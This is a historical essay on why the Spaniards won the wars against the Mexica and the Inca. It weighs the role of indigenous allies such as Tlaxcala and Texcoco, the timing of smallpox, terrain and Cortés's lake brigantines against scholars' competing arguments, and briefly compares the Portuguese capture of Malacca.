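After Otumba, the Spaniards reached Tlaxcala exhausted, mostly wounded and without cannon. The Tlaxcalans had just lost many men in the flight from Tenochtitlan, and they could have killed the surviving Spaniards or handed them to the Mexica. Instead, they fed and housed the Spaniards, and thirteen months later the two armies took Tenochtitlan together. Many historians now think that choices like this one, which indigenous rulers made for their own reasons, did more to decide the wars than anything the Spaniards brought.

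Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, concludes that the war was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, likewise argues that indigenous people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to Dyck, Restall has since regretted even the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who forged the alliances.

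Much of the evidence comes from the New Conquest History, a school that Jaramillo (2021) traces to *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), a collection edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk. Its historians read petitions, wills, painted histories and town records. These sources document allies whom Cortés barely mentioned, but the people who produced them had interests too. They were often asking the Crown for titles or privileges, so they had reason to exaggerate their service and leave out any past resistance.

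Carballo's *Native conquistadors* compares two pictures of the Spaniards' arrival in Tlaxcala in 1519. In the *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which Diego Muñoz Camargo took to Philip II, the local people bring Cortés turkeys and other food. On a map that Otomi on Tlaxcala's frontier painted for themselves, bearded horsemen behead people. Memories also changed with time. In a chapter of Huber and Schwaller's *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025), Robert Haskett traces the reputation of Zacarías de Santiago, a Tlaxcalan noble who visited Philip II in 1584. Later documents from his region describe him greeting Cortés in 1519, 65 years before that visit.

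### Why the empire's subjects could leave

The Mexica ruled loosely through local kings. This system, which Hassig calls hegemonic, worked only while those kings believed a Mexica army could reach and punish them.

HistoryNet, following Hassig's argument, calculates that an Aztec army carrying its own food could strike only 36 miles away. A force of 8,000 men covered about twelve miles a day on narrow roads. With one porter for every two soldiers, it could carry food for eight days, enough to march out for three days, fight for one, rest for one and march home for three. Aztec armies could fight hundreds of miles from the capital because they made the tributary towns along the road feed them.

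When a town changed sides, the Mexica lost its tribute and soldiers. The towns beyond it also became harder to punish, so their rulers had less reason to stay loyal. Brokmann (2021) notes that some cities that left the empire in 1521 did not join its attackers, but every departure made it harder for Tenochtitlan to carry on the war.

### What the allies wanted

Tlaxcala had been at war with the empire for nearly sixty years, and its position was getting worse. Its neighbour Huejotzingo had gone over to the Mexica in 1512 and come back only in 1517. Cholula had left Tlaxcala for the Mexica a year or two before Cortés arrived. HistoryNet guesses that the Tlaxcalans were no more than two decades from defeat. Even if they had destroyed the Spaniards, they would still have been surrounded.

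Tlaxcala was also divided internally. It was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king, and Hassig argues in *Xicotencatl* that a rivalry between two of the kings shaped its policy. Maxixcatzin ruled the province with the main market. His rival, Xicotencatl the Elder, was old and blind, but his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded the army. A victory over the Spaniards would have made the son the most powerful man in Tlaxcala, so Maxixcatzin had a personal reason to prefer peace. When the council ordered an end to the fighting in September 1519, the younger Xicotencatl refused. Maxixcatzin's troops and those of Huejotzingo then went home, which left him too weak to continue.

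Hassig sees Tlaxcalan politics behind the massacre at Cholula as well. The city was not on the way to Tenochtitlan, and he doubts that the Mexica army the Spaniards said was hiding nearby could have arrived in time. The massacre removed the rulers who had allied Cholula with the Mexica, brought the city back to Tlaxcala's side, and committed the Spaniards to a war with the Mexica. Hassig's case rests mainly on who benefited, but it explains the detour well.

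Texcoco was one of the three cities that ran the empire, so resentment of tribute cannot explain its defection. When its king Nezahualpilli died in 1515, Moctezuma backed one of his sons, Cacama, for the throne. Another son, Ixtlilxochitl, rebelled and held the north of the kingdom. By the time Cortés returned to the valley at the end of 1520, a third brother, Coanacoch, was king. He withdrew to Tenochtitlan with his loyal troops, and Ixtlilxochitl's party took over the city with Spanish help. Cortés gained soldiers, food and a base by the lake, while Ixtlilxochitl gained protection against his brother. Ixtlilxochitl's great-great-grandson, Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, later wrote an account of the war with the prince as its hero. Penn State University Press, which publishes a translation, calls the prince's alliance with Cortés decisive, but the account is a family history and may exaggerate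 his role.

Other peoples had their own reasons for fighting the Mexica. The Mexican historian Federico Navarrete writes in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* (2021) that Chalco wanted to undo a conquest from fifty years earlier, and Huejotzingo a more recent one. He suggests that some of the Otomi and the landless hoped for a social revolution. In his view, defeating the Mexica was almost the only aim they all shared.

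### How many allies there were and what they did

Estimates of how many allies Cortés had in the war against Tlaxcala in 1519 range from 50 to several thousand. HistoryNet counts 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters on the march inland. Cortés mentioned 700 warriors on a single raid. *La guerra de Tlaxcala* (Navarrete, 2019) refers to several thousand people from Cempoala.

The numbers for 1521 are much larger but hardly more certain. Navarrete (2021), in *El tamaño de la guerra de 1521*, estimates that about 100,000 attackers, with another 20,000 to 30,000 carriers and helpers, faced some 40,000 defenders. In an essay published two months earlier, he had put the Mexica side at 50,000. Cortés's 900 or so Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of the attackers. Cervera (2021) thinks nobody may ever know the true figures. Spaniards who wanted the credit had reason to play down their allies' part,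 and allied towns seeking rewards had reason to exaggerate it.

Food needs provide a rough check on the army's size. HistoryNet gives a man's daily ration as a little over two pounds of maize and a porter's load as 50 pounds. At that rate, 125,000 people would have eaten at least 5,000 loads a day for about eleven weeks. Canoes could bring much of this across the lake, so a force of 100,000 attackers is not impossible, but feeding them would have taken an enormous effort. Navarrete believes the war caused hunger well beyond Tenochtitlan because so many farmers from Tlaxcala and other allied states were away fighting.

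The Spaniards depended on this effort too. Navarrete says in *¿Qué tipo de guerra fue la llamada conquista?* (2021) that the Spaniards relied completely on indigenous hosts and allies for food during 25 of the war's 28 months. "Completely" is too strong, since Spanish horsemen also raided villages and markets for supplies. But the Spaniards could not have spent the winter of 1519 in Tenochtitlan or the summer of 1520 in Tlaxcala without people willing to feed them.

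Allies also guided the Spaniards and told them which groups were enemies of each other, with Marina translating. Under the shipwright Martín López, Tlaxcalans cut and shaped the timber for the brigantines, and porters carried it over the mountains to Texcoco. During the final siege, the allies filled in canals so that horses could cross, and pulled down houses.

Allied infantry did most of the fighting. Navarrete describes the Spanish guns and crossbows as one phase of battles that began and ended with large clashes between indigenous armies. That phase mattered, according to HistoryNet, because two Mesoamerican armies with the same weapons could seldom break each other's lines, so the larger one usually won by outflanking the smaller. The Tlaxcalans had seen Spanish fire break up their own ranks in 1519. A few hundred Spaniards could open a gap in the enemy line, but they needed thousands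 of Tlaxcalans to exploit it. The Tlaxcalans sometimes hid a few Spaniards in indigenous dress among their own men until the Mexica had committed to an attack.

### Andean allies and Inca factions

Allies help to explain what happened after Atahualpa's capture, but not the capture itself, because Pizarro had almost no Andean soldiers with him at Cajamarca. The civil war had left many people ready to welcome anyone who would fight Atahualpa's generals. Manco, who belonged to the losing side, was a fugitive when he met Pizarro outside Cuzco in November 1533. He soon raised several thousand men to help the Spaniards pursue Atahualpa's general Quisquis. When Manco himself rebelled in 1536, his half-brother Paullu stayed on the Spanish side, and Almagro crowned him in Manco's place the following year.

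The Huanca lived in the Mantaro valley around Jauja, on the road from Cajamarca to Cuzco. They had supported Huascar, and Atahualpa's army was occupying their valley. They welcomed the Spaniards in 1533 and supplied them with soldiers, porters, llamas and maize for many years. Their lords recorded this aid on knotted cords, listing what the Spaniards had looted separately from what the Huanca had given. Around 1560 they had the cords read out to the royal court in Lima, hoping for a reward. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published the petitions in the early 1970s, long before the term "New Conquest History" was in use.

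The Cañari, from what is now southern Ecuador, had also backed Huascar, and Atahualpa had massacred many of them for it. Thousands joined the captain Sebastián de Belalcázar when he marched on Quito in 1534, as Dyck notes in his review of a book by the geographer George Lovell. The Cañari and Chachapoya who helped hold Cuzco against Manco outnumbered the Spaniards there by more than two to one. Some of the relief at Lima came through Pizarro's family tie to Contarhuacho, a ruler in the province of Huaylas, who sent soldiers to defend the city. Her daughter Quispe Sisa, a half-sister of Atahualpa, had a daughter with Pizarro.

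Fewer alliances with the Spanish are documented in Peru than in Mexico, and nobody has a reliable total for the Andean soldiers on the Spanish side. Even so, Andeans fought on both sides of Manco's revolt.

### Did Spanish power hold the alliance together?

In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend argues that the allies stayed loyal because Spanish weapons and ships made the Spaniards the safer side. She starts with the war of September 1519, when Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one of which had over 3,000 houses. He wrote that the Tlaxcalans would rather become vassals than see their houses destroyed and their women and children killed.

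Navarrete tells much the same story but draws a different conclusion. Cortés cut off the hands of fifty Tlaxcalan envoys whom a lord from Cempoala had accused of spying, then attacked a sleeping town of some 20,000 people. The town's ruler changed sides that day, and the four lords of Tlaxcala offered their friendship the next. Navarrete thinks this apparently limitless violence persuaded them, and that Spanish weapons were important but not decisive. But the effect of the violence is hard to separate from that of Spanish military advantages. The raids relied on horsemen who could strike before dawn and get away, and the Tlaxcalans would have responded with similar violence if they had been able to break into the Spanish camp.

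Townsend's evidence from 1520 and 1521 concerns the empire's subject towns. After the Noche Triste, the Mexica offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that stayed loyal, while the Spaniards burned towns that received Mexica messengers. In mid-1520, seven ships arrived on the coast with men and supplies. Francisco de Aguilar, one of Cortés's soldiers, remembered towns offering themselves peacefully after ships came. Some allies left during the siege, and the usual explanation for their return is that the victory Mexica priests had promised within eight days had not come. Townsend points out that, in Cortés's account, they returned just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows.

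It is not clear that the ship brought them back. Cortés reports the two events one after the other, and both explanations could be true. Hassig notes that allies in Mesoamerican wars commonly joined or left a side depending on how the fighting was going, and were not punished for it. The towns around the lake seem to have been waiting to see who would win, as they would have in any war. Ships made a Spanish victory look more likely, as did each town that had already joined the Spaniards.

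Tlaxcala fits Townsend's argument less well. The Spaniards were at their weakest when they arrived in July 1520, and Xicotencatl the Younger argued for abandoning them. According to some accounts, the Mexica offered to share their empire with Tlaxcala if it did so. The council renewed the alliance anyway, in return for more than before, including rule over Cholula, Huejotzingo and Tepeaca. Cortés's next campaign was against Tepeaca. If the Tlaxcalans had simply been following the stronger side, they should have left then. Townsend could reply that they already knew more ships would come, and Narváez's fleet had given them good reason to think so.

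This was at least the second time the Tlaxcalans had spared the Spaniards. HistoryNet estimates that in September 1519 Cortés's porters could have carried enough ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. Hassig believes the Tlaxcalans were winning and counts more than 45 Spanish dead. That figure comes from Díaz and includes men who had died of disease and cold. The daytime battles Hassig describes account for only three deaths. But even without winning a battle, the Tlaxcalans could have defeated the Spaniards by surrounding their camp and waiting.

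Navarrete goes further and argues that the allies also chose the strategy. He follows Brokmann's suggestion that Cortés wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly and recover his lost treasure. In this account, the allies made him spend months detaching the empire's tributaries, which destroyed the tribute system he had hoped to take over. The campaigns suited the Tlaxcalans, but Cortés was in no condition to attack the capital in the autumn of 1520, so he may have agreed to them readily.

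The execution of Xicotencatl the Younger suggests that the balance had shifted by the following spring. Cortés had him hanged shortly before the siege, supposedly for deserting. Hassig doubts the charge, because other allies left without punishment and Xicotencatl had brought his army to Texcoco only to abandon it the same night. He suspects that Cortés and a rival Tlaxcalan general wanted Xicotencatl out of the way. Cortés could now execute the commander of his largest ally, though probably only because other Tlaxcalans approved.

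Hassig and Townsend disagree less than they first appear to. HistoryNet, which calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory, says the Tlaxcalans spared the Spaniards because Spanish arms could do what their own could not. The Tlaxcalan council would have seen the value of those weapons whether it feared them or wanted to use them. The two sides disagree mainly about who was using whom, and the answer probably changed between 1519 and 1521.

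### Why the Spaniards ended up ruling

Even if Tlaxcala led the war, it did not inherit the empire, partly because its rulers expected a different kind of peace. Carballo explains that they were used to loose rule like that of the Mexica, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct control. Navarrete thinks the allies hoped for a settlement like the one that followed the defeat of Azcapotzalco, the city that had dominated the valley before the Mexica. Under such a settlement, Tenochtitlan would have surrendered, changed its rulers and survived. But Cuauhtemoc killed his rivals among the nobility and fought on, and the attackers destroyed the city.

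In another essay, Brokmann (2021) explains that a European conquest continued after the fighting ended, until the victors had established sovereignty, taxation and Christianity throughout the territory.

The allies were also badly placed to resist this. Hassig writes that there were no "Indian versus Spanish interests" at the time, only those of the Tlaxcalans, the Mexica, the people of Texcoco and so on. Restall has described the war as one between two triple alliances, one led by Tlaxcala. Grunberg (2022), reviewing the Spanish edition of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, objects that no source mentions a Tlaxcalan triple alliance. He argues that Cortés placed himself above the coalition as the representative of a new king. This probably helped the allies at first. Chalco and Texcoco had never united behind Tlaxcala, but each could make its own agreement with an outsider. Once the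 Mexica were defeated, however, only the Spaniards had ties to all the allies, and each ally faced them alone.

New ships and new epidemics then moved the balance further in the Spaniards' favour, as did the allies, who kept fighting for Spain. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew 2012) describes many thousands of people from central Mexico and Oaxaca invading Central America alongside a few hundred Spaniards. Huber argues in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* that the wartime alliances became a foundation of colonial rule.

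Many of the allies did not think they had lost. In the same book, Stephanie Wood finds little evidence in Nahuatl texts that their writers saw themselves as a conquered people. The Tlaxcalans won recognition as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" and kept that status through the rest of the sixteenth century, though they had to petition the king of Spain repeatedly to respect it. They had also demanded control of Cholula, Huejotzingo and Tepeaca in 1520, but those towns answered to Spanish officials instead.

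## What the order of events in Mexico shows

Cortés had steel, horses and Spanish tactics from the day he landed in Mexico. Smallpox reached the coast a year later and the capital about five months after that. His army of allies grew to tens of thousands only in 1521, and he had no fleet of brigantines until the end of April that year. Because he gained these advantages at different times, historians can compare what he could do before and after each one.

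*Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig, 2016) gives dates, forces and results for most of the war up to the siege, and the table mainly follows it for that period. The table omits the massacres at Cholula and Toxcatl, and the night attack on Narváez, in which both sides were Spanish.

| Engagement | Smallpox | Horses | Indigenous allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cintla (or Centla), Gulf coast, March 1519 | Not yet in Mexico | Effective on open ground | Few or none | Spanish victory |
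| Tlaxcala, September 1519 | Not yet in Mexico | Effective on open ground | Between 50 and several thousand | Spaniards held out, then made an alliance |
| Tenochtitlan and the Noche Triste, 24 June–1 July 1520 | On the coast, not in the city | Little use in streets and on causeways | At least 2,000 | Mexica victory |
| Otumba, July 1520 | Spreading inland | Effective on open ground | Survivors of the retreat | Spanish and Tlaxcalan victory |
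| Tepeaca and nearby towns, August–December 1520 | Arrived during the campaign | Effective on open ground | Tlaxcalans, number uncertain | Spanish and Tlaxcalan victory |
| Iztapalapa, January 1521 | Epidemic in the capital just over | No use once the town flooded | Number uncertain | Mexica victory |
| Tlacopan, early 1521 | Epidemic over | Useful on the way, less so at the causeway | Number uncertain | Spaniards took several towns, then retreated |
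| Xochimilco, April 1521 | Epidemic over | Mexica stopped a charge at a bridge | Number uncertain | Disputed |
| Battle on the lake, 31 May 1521 | Epidemic over | Not involved | Possibly thousands of canoes | Spanish and allied victory |
| Assault of 30 June 1521 | Epidemic over | Little use; Mexica captured four | Tens of thousands | Mexica victory |
| Last weeks of the siege, July–13 August 1521 | Epidemic over | Effective where houses had gone | Tens of thousands | Mexica surrender |

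The date of the battle of Otumba is uncertain. The World History Encyclopedia gives 7 July and Daniel gives 14 July, but according to Hassig the Spaniards were safe in Tlaxcala by 11 July, so the earlier date is more likely.

Terrain is a much better guide to who won than the arrival of smallpox. The Spaniards won on open ground both before and after the epidemic. They lost among canals and causeways in June 1520 and again in 1521, when the epidemic was over.

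### Before smallpox reached the city

In his first seven months in Mexico, Cortés won his battles, made the Tlaxcalan alliance and entered Tenochtitlan without help from disease. But in June 1520 he could not hold even his own quarters in the capital. He returned from the coast with about 1,300 Spaniards, probably the most he ever led, and 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors. Most of the Spaniards were Narváez's men. The Mexica let him in on 24 June and trapped him in the palace where Alvarado's garrison was already under siege. His sorties failed, and within a week he had used up most of his gunpowder and nearly all his food.

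The causeways had gaps spanned by removable bridges, so the Mexica could cut off an army by taking the bridges away. Cortés had his men make a portable bridge, and they left at midnight on 30 June in a thunderstorm. According to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*, the Mexica seized this bridge, trapping the people still behind it.

Cortés had earlier been able to leave the island by water, because the shipwright Martín López had built him four small ships during the winter. The Spaniards used them to explore and map the lake. In the American Historical Association's *Cortes Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan*, an extract from Cortés's second letter, messengers tell him on the coast that the Mexica have burned all four. The Spanish historian Esteban Mira Caballos dates the burning to after the Noche Triste, but Cortés wrote only a few months after the event, and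 his version explains why he had to leave by a causeway.

Hassig thinks more than 860 Spaniards died and fewer than 500 escaped, while Townsend estimates only 400 to 600 deaths in *Burying the White Gods*. Cortés's later figures support Hassig. When he reviewed his army in December 1520, he had 590 men with him and 60 more at Tepeaca, but about 150 of these 650 had arrived by sea since the retreat. That leaves about 500 survivors, unless several hundred others had gone home or died in the meantime.

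Cortés lost despite his steel, horses and guns. Smallpox had not yet reached Tenochtitlan, but he also had no ships and only a small fraction of the allies he would have a year later.

### Smallpox and the change of rulers

Cortés seems to have left Cuba just before smallpox arrived there. Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)* describes an outbreak that began in December 1518 among enslaved Africans in the mines of Hispaniola. By May 1519 it had killed a third of the island's remaining native people, and it then spread to Cuba and Puerto Rico. Narváez's fleet carried it to the mainland in April or May 1520.

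According to McCaa, smallpox did not reach Tepeaca and Tlaxcala, 150 miles from the coast, until September. Cortés had marched from Cempoala to Tenochtitlan in June, soon after the outbreak began at Cempoala, but his army does not seem to have started an epidemic in the capital. The epidemic there began in September or October. By then Cortés was already planning to return, and in late September he told López to build a new fleet. His letter to the king of 30 October mentions the ships but not smallpox. The epidemic may have encouraged him later, but it was not the reason he decided to go back.

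The epidemic's most important victim was Cuitlahuac. Francis Brooks, who thought the outbreak was mild, said that no source gives the cause of Cuitlahuac's death, and dated it to August or September. McCaa shows that Brooks was wrong on both points. The Annals of Tenochtitlan, a Nahuatl text, attribute his death to the pustules and date it to the end of Quecholli, a month that fell in late November or early December. In the accompanying picture, small globes representing the pustules surround Cuitlahuac's shrouded body. A later Nahuatl chronicle dates his death to 3 December and adds that smallpox also killed his little son. If he ruled for eighty days, as the annals state, the Mexica did not formally install him until mid-September, more than two months after Moctezuma's death.

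Cuitlahuac never made the raids by which a new ruler asserted his authority, and smallpox was not the only reason. Hassig points out that he became ruler while his people were busy in their fields. Farm work kept them from fighting in the late summer, and smallpox struck in the autumn, about when the end of the harvest would have freed them. During these months, Cortés was taking the towns around Tepeaca.

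In December, Cortés spent two or three days in Cholula settling who would succeed the lords who had died. He then went to Tlaxcala, where he recognised the son of his dead friend Maxixcatzin, a boy of twelve or thirteen. But in *Letters of Cortes* (1908), an English edition, the Tlaxcalans present the boy as the heir and ask Cortés to confirm him, so he had less power than if he had chosen the ruler himself. He still benefited from having a child in the place of one of Tlaxcala's two most powerful men.

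Cortés set out for the Valley of Mexico on 28 December, only weeks after the sixty-day outbreak in the capital had ended. He chose the steepest of three passes because he expected it to be the least guarded. His scouts found the road blocked with freshly cut pines and cypresses, in woods too thick for horses, and feared an ambush. Nobody attacked. Cortés thought he had surprised the Mexica, but they had blocked the road because they knew he might come that way. Smallpox may have left them with too few healthy men to defend it as well.

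If so, they recovered quickly. At Iztapalapa in January, they broke the dikes and flooded the town after the Spaniards had entered it, then attacked from canoes and drove them out. At Tlacopan they forced the Spaniards to retreat. In April the two sides fought again at Xochimilco. Hassig counts this battle as a Spanish defeat, but Mira Caballos (2021), in *El arma naval en la conquista de Tenochtitlan*, counts it as a Spanish victory and writes that Cuauhtemoc sent 10,000 soldiers by land and 2,000 canoes to defend the town. Even if these numbers are much too high, Cuauhtemoc could still send an army out of the city and challenge the Spaniards on the shore four months after the epidemic.

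The Mexica did better in these battles than in the campaign as a whole. Cortés was circling the lake and taking their allied towns one by one, so even when he had to retreat, Tenochtitlan had fewer places to get help from. But he still had no effective way to fight the Mexica canoes.

### The brigantines

C. Harvey Gardiner, an American historian, argued that ships were that answer. He thought that Cortés's infantry, cavalry and artillery had all stalled in front of the island, and that Cortés could regain the initiative only by controlling the lake. According to the bookseller Readings' page on Gardiner's 1956 book, *Naval Power in the Conquest of Mexico*, the use of ships brought about the fall of Tenochtitlan and therefore of all Mexico.

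Cortés first considered building six ships, but López told him he would need at least twelve for a lake that size. They settled on thirteen. Tlaxcalans felled oak and pine on a nearby volcano and shaped the pieces under López's direction, numbering each one. Porters carried sails, rigging and ironwork up from Vera Cruz, where Cortés had stripped them from the ships he ran aground in 1519. It was the dry season, so the builders had to dam a river at Tlaxcala to make it deep enough to test the ships, which they then took apart.

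In late February 1521, about 8,000 porters carried the pieces of the ships more than sixty miles over the mountains to Texcoco. *Masters of the Land*, a study of the indigenous role in the project, counts 20,000 Tlaxcalan warriors guarding them, while Mira Caballos counts about 8,000. Both mention only 215 Spaniards. The column arrived on its fourth day, though Mira Caballos writes that the journey took fifty days. He may have been thinking of the roughly fifty days that people from Texcoco spent digging a canal to launch the ships.

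The builders needed a canal because the shipyard stood well back from the lake, where it was harder to attack. The Mexica still tried to burn the ships at least three times. The canal was 9,100 feet long and twelve feet wide and deep. Some early sources put the workforce at 400,000, while others describe shifts of at least 8,000 a day. Over fifty days, 8,000 people a day would have done 400,000 days of work, which is probably where the larger number came from. Even 8,000 a day looks high, since each person would have had to dig only about three cubic feet of earth a day, though some must have been cutting stakes, carrying stone or building the twelve dams that raised the water. The builders launched the ships on 28 April.

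*Masters of the Land* argues that indigenous labour and knowledge of water made the project succeed, and that historians have given López and his Spanish carpenters too much credit. This is convincing for the canal, because the people of Texcoco knew that kind of work well. But the ships were European in design, and nothing like them had fought on the lake before López built his first four. Neither Cortés nor his allies could have produced the fleet alone.

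Most of the ships were about 42 feet long. Each had sails, six oars a side and a small cannon in the bow, and sat too high in the water to board easily from a canoe. They used much of Cortés's resources, including fourteen of his eighteen cannon. Mira Caballos gives each ship 25 men, twelve of them crossbowmen or arquebusiers, for a total of about 325. This cannot be quite right, because thirteen such crews would need 156 shooters and Cortés had only 118 in his whole army. Cortés's own figure, in the extract from his third letter in Fitch's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan* (2004), is a little over 250. Few of his men wanted to serve on the ships, since rowing was dishonourable and offered less chance of plunder. He picked mainly sailors and promised them an equal share.

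### Reinforcements by sea

Cortés could spare so many men for the ships because his army had been growing. At the December review he had 40 horsemen, 550 foot soldiers and eight or nine cannon, but very little powder. By the muster of April 1521, he had roughly twice as many horses and cannon, despite the fighting around the lake.

Some of these reinforcements reached Cortés by accident. Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, had been trying to found a colony farther up the coast at Pánuco, but the local people drove his men off. One of his ships reached Vera Cruz with about thirty men. Another brought about 120 men and some fifteen horses. A storm then drove it up the coast and it began to leak, so its captain beached it and joined Cortés. Other ships came because Cortés had sent money to Hispaniola for men, horses and weapons.

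Spanish failures elsewhere could therefore make Cortés stronger, as Narváez's failure had. The Mexica could also replace men and canoes, but only from a territory that shrank whenever another town changed sides.

### The siege by land and water

Tenochtitlan had no European-style walls because the lake protected it. Three main causeways joined it to the shore. The lake water was too salty to drink, so the city depended on an aqueduct from Chapultepec, to the west. Thousands of canoes brought in its food.

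Hassig dates the start of the assault to 22 May, when three columns set out for the shore ends of the causeways. Alvarado went to Tlacopan, Cristóbal de Olid to Coyoacan, and Gonzalo de Sandoval later to Iztapalapa. Each had about 200 Spaniards and, by Hassig's estimate, 20,000 to 25,000 allies. The Mexica sent troops to protect the aqueduct, but Olid's men drove them off and broke it. When the Spaniards then tried to advance near Tlacopan, the Mexica attacked from their armoured canoes. Eight Spaniards died, about fifty were wounded, and the rest retreated.

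This defeat is good evidence for Gardiner's argument. The attackers had steel, horses, guns and tens of thousands of allies, and smallpox had already struck the city, but they could not advance along a causeway while the Mexica held the water beside it. Montero García (2023) likewise argues that the causeways were too narrow and too well defended for attacks along them to succeed.

The ships first fought on 31 May. In Fitch's *Cortes Begins to Retake Tenochtitlan with Brigantines* (2004), another extract from the letter, Cortés describes landing 150 men on a fortified hill in the lake and seeing a fleet of more than 500 canoes come out to meet him. Mira Caballos puts the number at 2,000. The canoes stopped about two bowshots away. Cortés waited too, because he wanted his first battle on the lake to be a frightening victory. Then a wind rose off the land behind him. The ships sailed straight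 into the canoes, broke a great many of them and chased the rest for three leagues, back to the city.

Cortés was lucky with the wind, and he may also have had help from several thousand Texcocan canoes under Ixtlilxochitl. Mira Caballos places them in the battle, but Cortés does not mention them in his account. When Olid's men saw the enemy canoes scatter, they immediately advanced more than a league along the causeway towards the city, with the ships protecting them on one side.

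After that, the ships hunted supply canoes at night. One captain, Juan Jaramillo, destroyed twelve on a single patrol. But the blockade was never complete. The Mexica used the northern causeway until Alvarado noticed the traffic and Cortés ordered a camp there, and some canoes always slipped past in the dark. Thirteen ships could not patrol the whole lake, so allied canoes and the towns on the shore had to enforce much of the blockade. The old men who spoke to Sahagún's assistants remembered people from Xochimilco, which had changed sides, surrounding them in boats.

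Mira Caballos thinks it pointless to ask, as Gardiner and Hassig have, whether the navy or the army won, because neither could have succeeded without the other. Cortés called the ships "the key of the whole war". In 1565, seventeen of his former soldiers testified that the ships were one of the main reasons the city fell. But the Tlaxcalans had chosen these witnesses, and wanted the Crown to reward them for helping to build the ships. Gardiner relied heavily on papers left by López, who spent years suing for payment. The Mexica's attempts to burn the fleet are better evidence of its importance, since the Mexica had no reason to exaggerate it.

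Gardiner is right that ships were essential to this attack, but they probably didn't decide the war by themselves, because the city held out for more than ten weeks after losing control of the lake.

### The fight for the city

Each day the attackers filled in gaps in the causeways and streets, and each night the Mexica reopened them. In one fight, stakes in the lakebed kept the ships from reaching Alvarado's men, who suffered heavy losses.

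Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* dates the attackers' worst day to 30 June, exactly a year after the Noche Triste. They had pushed deep into the city when Mexica warriors rushed out of hiding and drove them into the water. Fitch's *Mexica Capture and Sacrifice Spaniards and Their Horses* (2004), an extract from Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, puts the captives at 53 Spaniards, many of their allies and four horses. Other counts of the Spaniards run from about forty to sixty. The Mexica sacrificed the captives and strung up the heads on a rack, with the Spaniards' heads above the horses'.

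By then Cortés had every advantage historians have credited for his eventual victory, and he still lost this battle. Winning it did not help the Mexica much. The allies who had deserted Cortés soon came back, and in the meantime his ships stayed on the lake and little food reached the city.

Cortés then decided to destroy Tenochtitlan as he advanced. He told the king that he knew of no other way to end the danger, although he thought the city "the most beautiful object in the world" (quoted in Fitch's *Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*, 2004). Houses gave the Mexica roofs to fight from and cover for ambushes. When the allies pulled down the houses and filled the canals with rubble, they removed these advantages and gave the horsemen open ground on an island in a lake.

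Cannon played a smaller part in this than one might expect in a siege. If the ships carried fourteen of the fifteen small bronze guns, only one bronze gun and the three large iron guns were left for use on land. Guns could break up a barricade or a packed crowd, but powder was scarce, and the ships had used up their supply on their first day of battle. The attackers therefore levelled most of the city by hand.

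The Mexica were starving by this time. They ate lizards, swallows, maize straw, roasted leather and even mud bricks. Many also died of dysentery from drinking salty water, though heavy rain replaced some of the water they had lost with the aqueduct. Disease was killing people in Tenochtitlan during the siege, but the illness Book 12 describes came from the blockade. In Fitch's *Spaniards Construct Catapult Battering Ram* (2004), Cortés reports that he held seven eighths of the city and had found half-eaten roots and bark in the streets. He stopped fighting for some days to offer terms, but the Mexica fought on. On 13 August, one of the ships, under García Holguín, caught Cuauhtemoc in a canoe, and the war ended.

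### How much difference smallpox made

The long defence and the victory of 30 June are strong evidence that smallpox had not broken Mexica resistance, but it had surely reduced their numbers. Navarrete estimates that 40,000 people defended the city. If smallpox had killed 30 per cent of the fighting men, there would have been about 57,000 defenders without the epidemic. But smallpox had struck the allies too, so the attacking army would also have been larger without it.

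A larger population would have given the Mexica more fighters, but it would also have used up their food sooner during the blockade. Smallpox deaths may therefore have helped them hold out longer, although the epidemic probably also reduced their food stores because it struck around harvest time.

Smallpox seems to have helped Cortés more in the autumn and winter before the siege, when he had a small army, hardly any gunpowder and no finished fleet. A strong Mexica attack on Tlaxcala or Tepeaca might have destroyed him or persuaded his allies to abandon him. No such attack came, and from October to December smallpox did more than anything else to keep the Mexica at home. They had also lost many of their leaders in the spring and summer, and in the summer their men had been needed in the fields.

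Cuitlahuac's death meant that the Mexica had to choose a new ruler for the second time in a few months, but it did not make them more willing to surrender. Cuauhtemoc turned down Cortés's offers of peace until almost none of the city was left.

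## What campaigns without one of the advantages show

In campaigns elsewhere, Europeans often fought without one or more of the advantages they had in Mexico and Peru. These campaigns can help test how much steel and horses mattered, which is hard to judge from the order of events in Mexico because Cortés always had both. They can also help test how he would have fared against a people with no capital to besiege, which the order of events in Mexico doesn't show at all.

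### The Portuguese in Asia

New diseases gave the Portuguese no advantage in Asia, because smallpox and measles had circulated there for centuries. In August 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque, their governor in India, captured Malacca, a port on the strait through which ships sailed between India and China. The defenders outnumbered the Portuguese by nearly twenty to one, according to the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* Albuquerque's men landed and used pikes to drive back the sultan's war elephants.

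Those odds depend on the source. Military Wiki gives Albuquerque 700 Portuguese and 300 men from Malabar in India, and the usual figure for the defenders is 20,000. But other accounts give him 1,500 Portuguese and 800 auxiliaries, which brings the odds below nine to one. World History Encyclopedia's *Portuguese Malacca* also describes the army with the elephants as small. Hindu merchants in the city helped the Portuguese in the hope of more trade, and one of them had smuggled out letters from Portuguese prisoners. EBSCO also stresses the political instability under the sultan, Mahmud Shah.

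The Portuguese held the port of Malacca for 130 years but did not take over the sultan's realm. Sultan Mahmud Shah escaped, set up a new court on the island of Bintan and raided Malacca from there. He repelled an attack on Bintan by about 600 Portuguese in October 1521, two months after Tenochtitlan fell.

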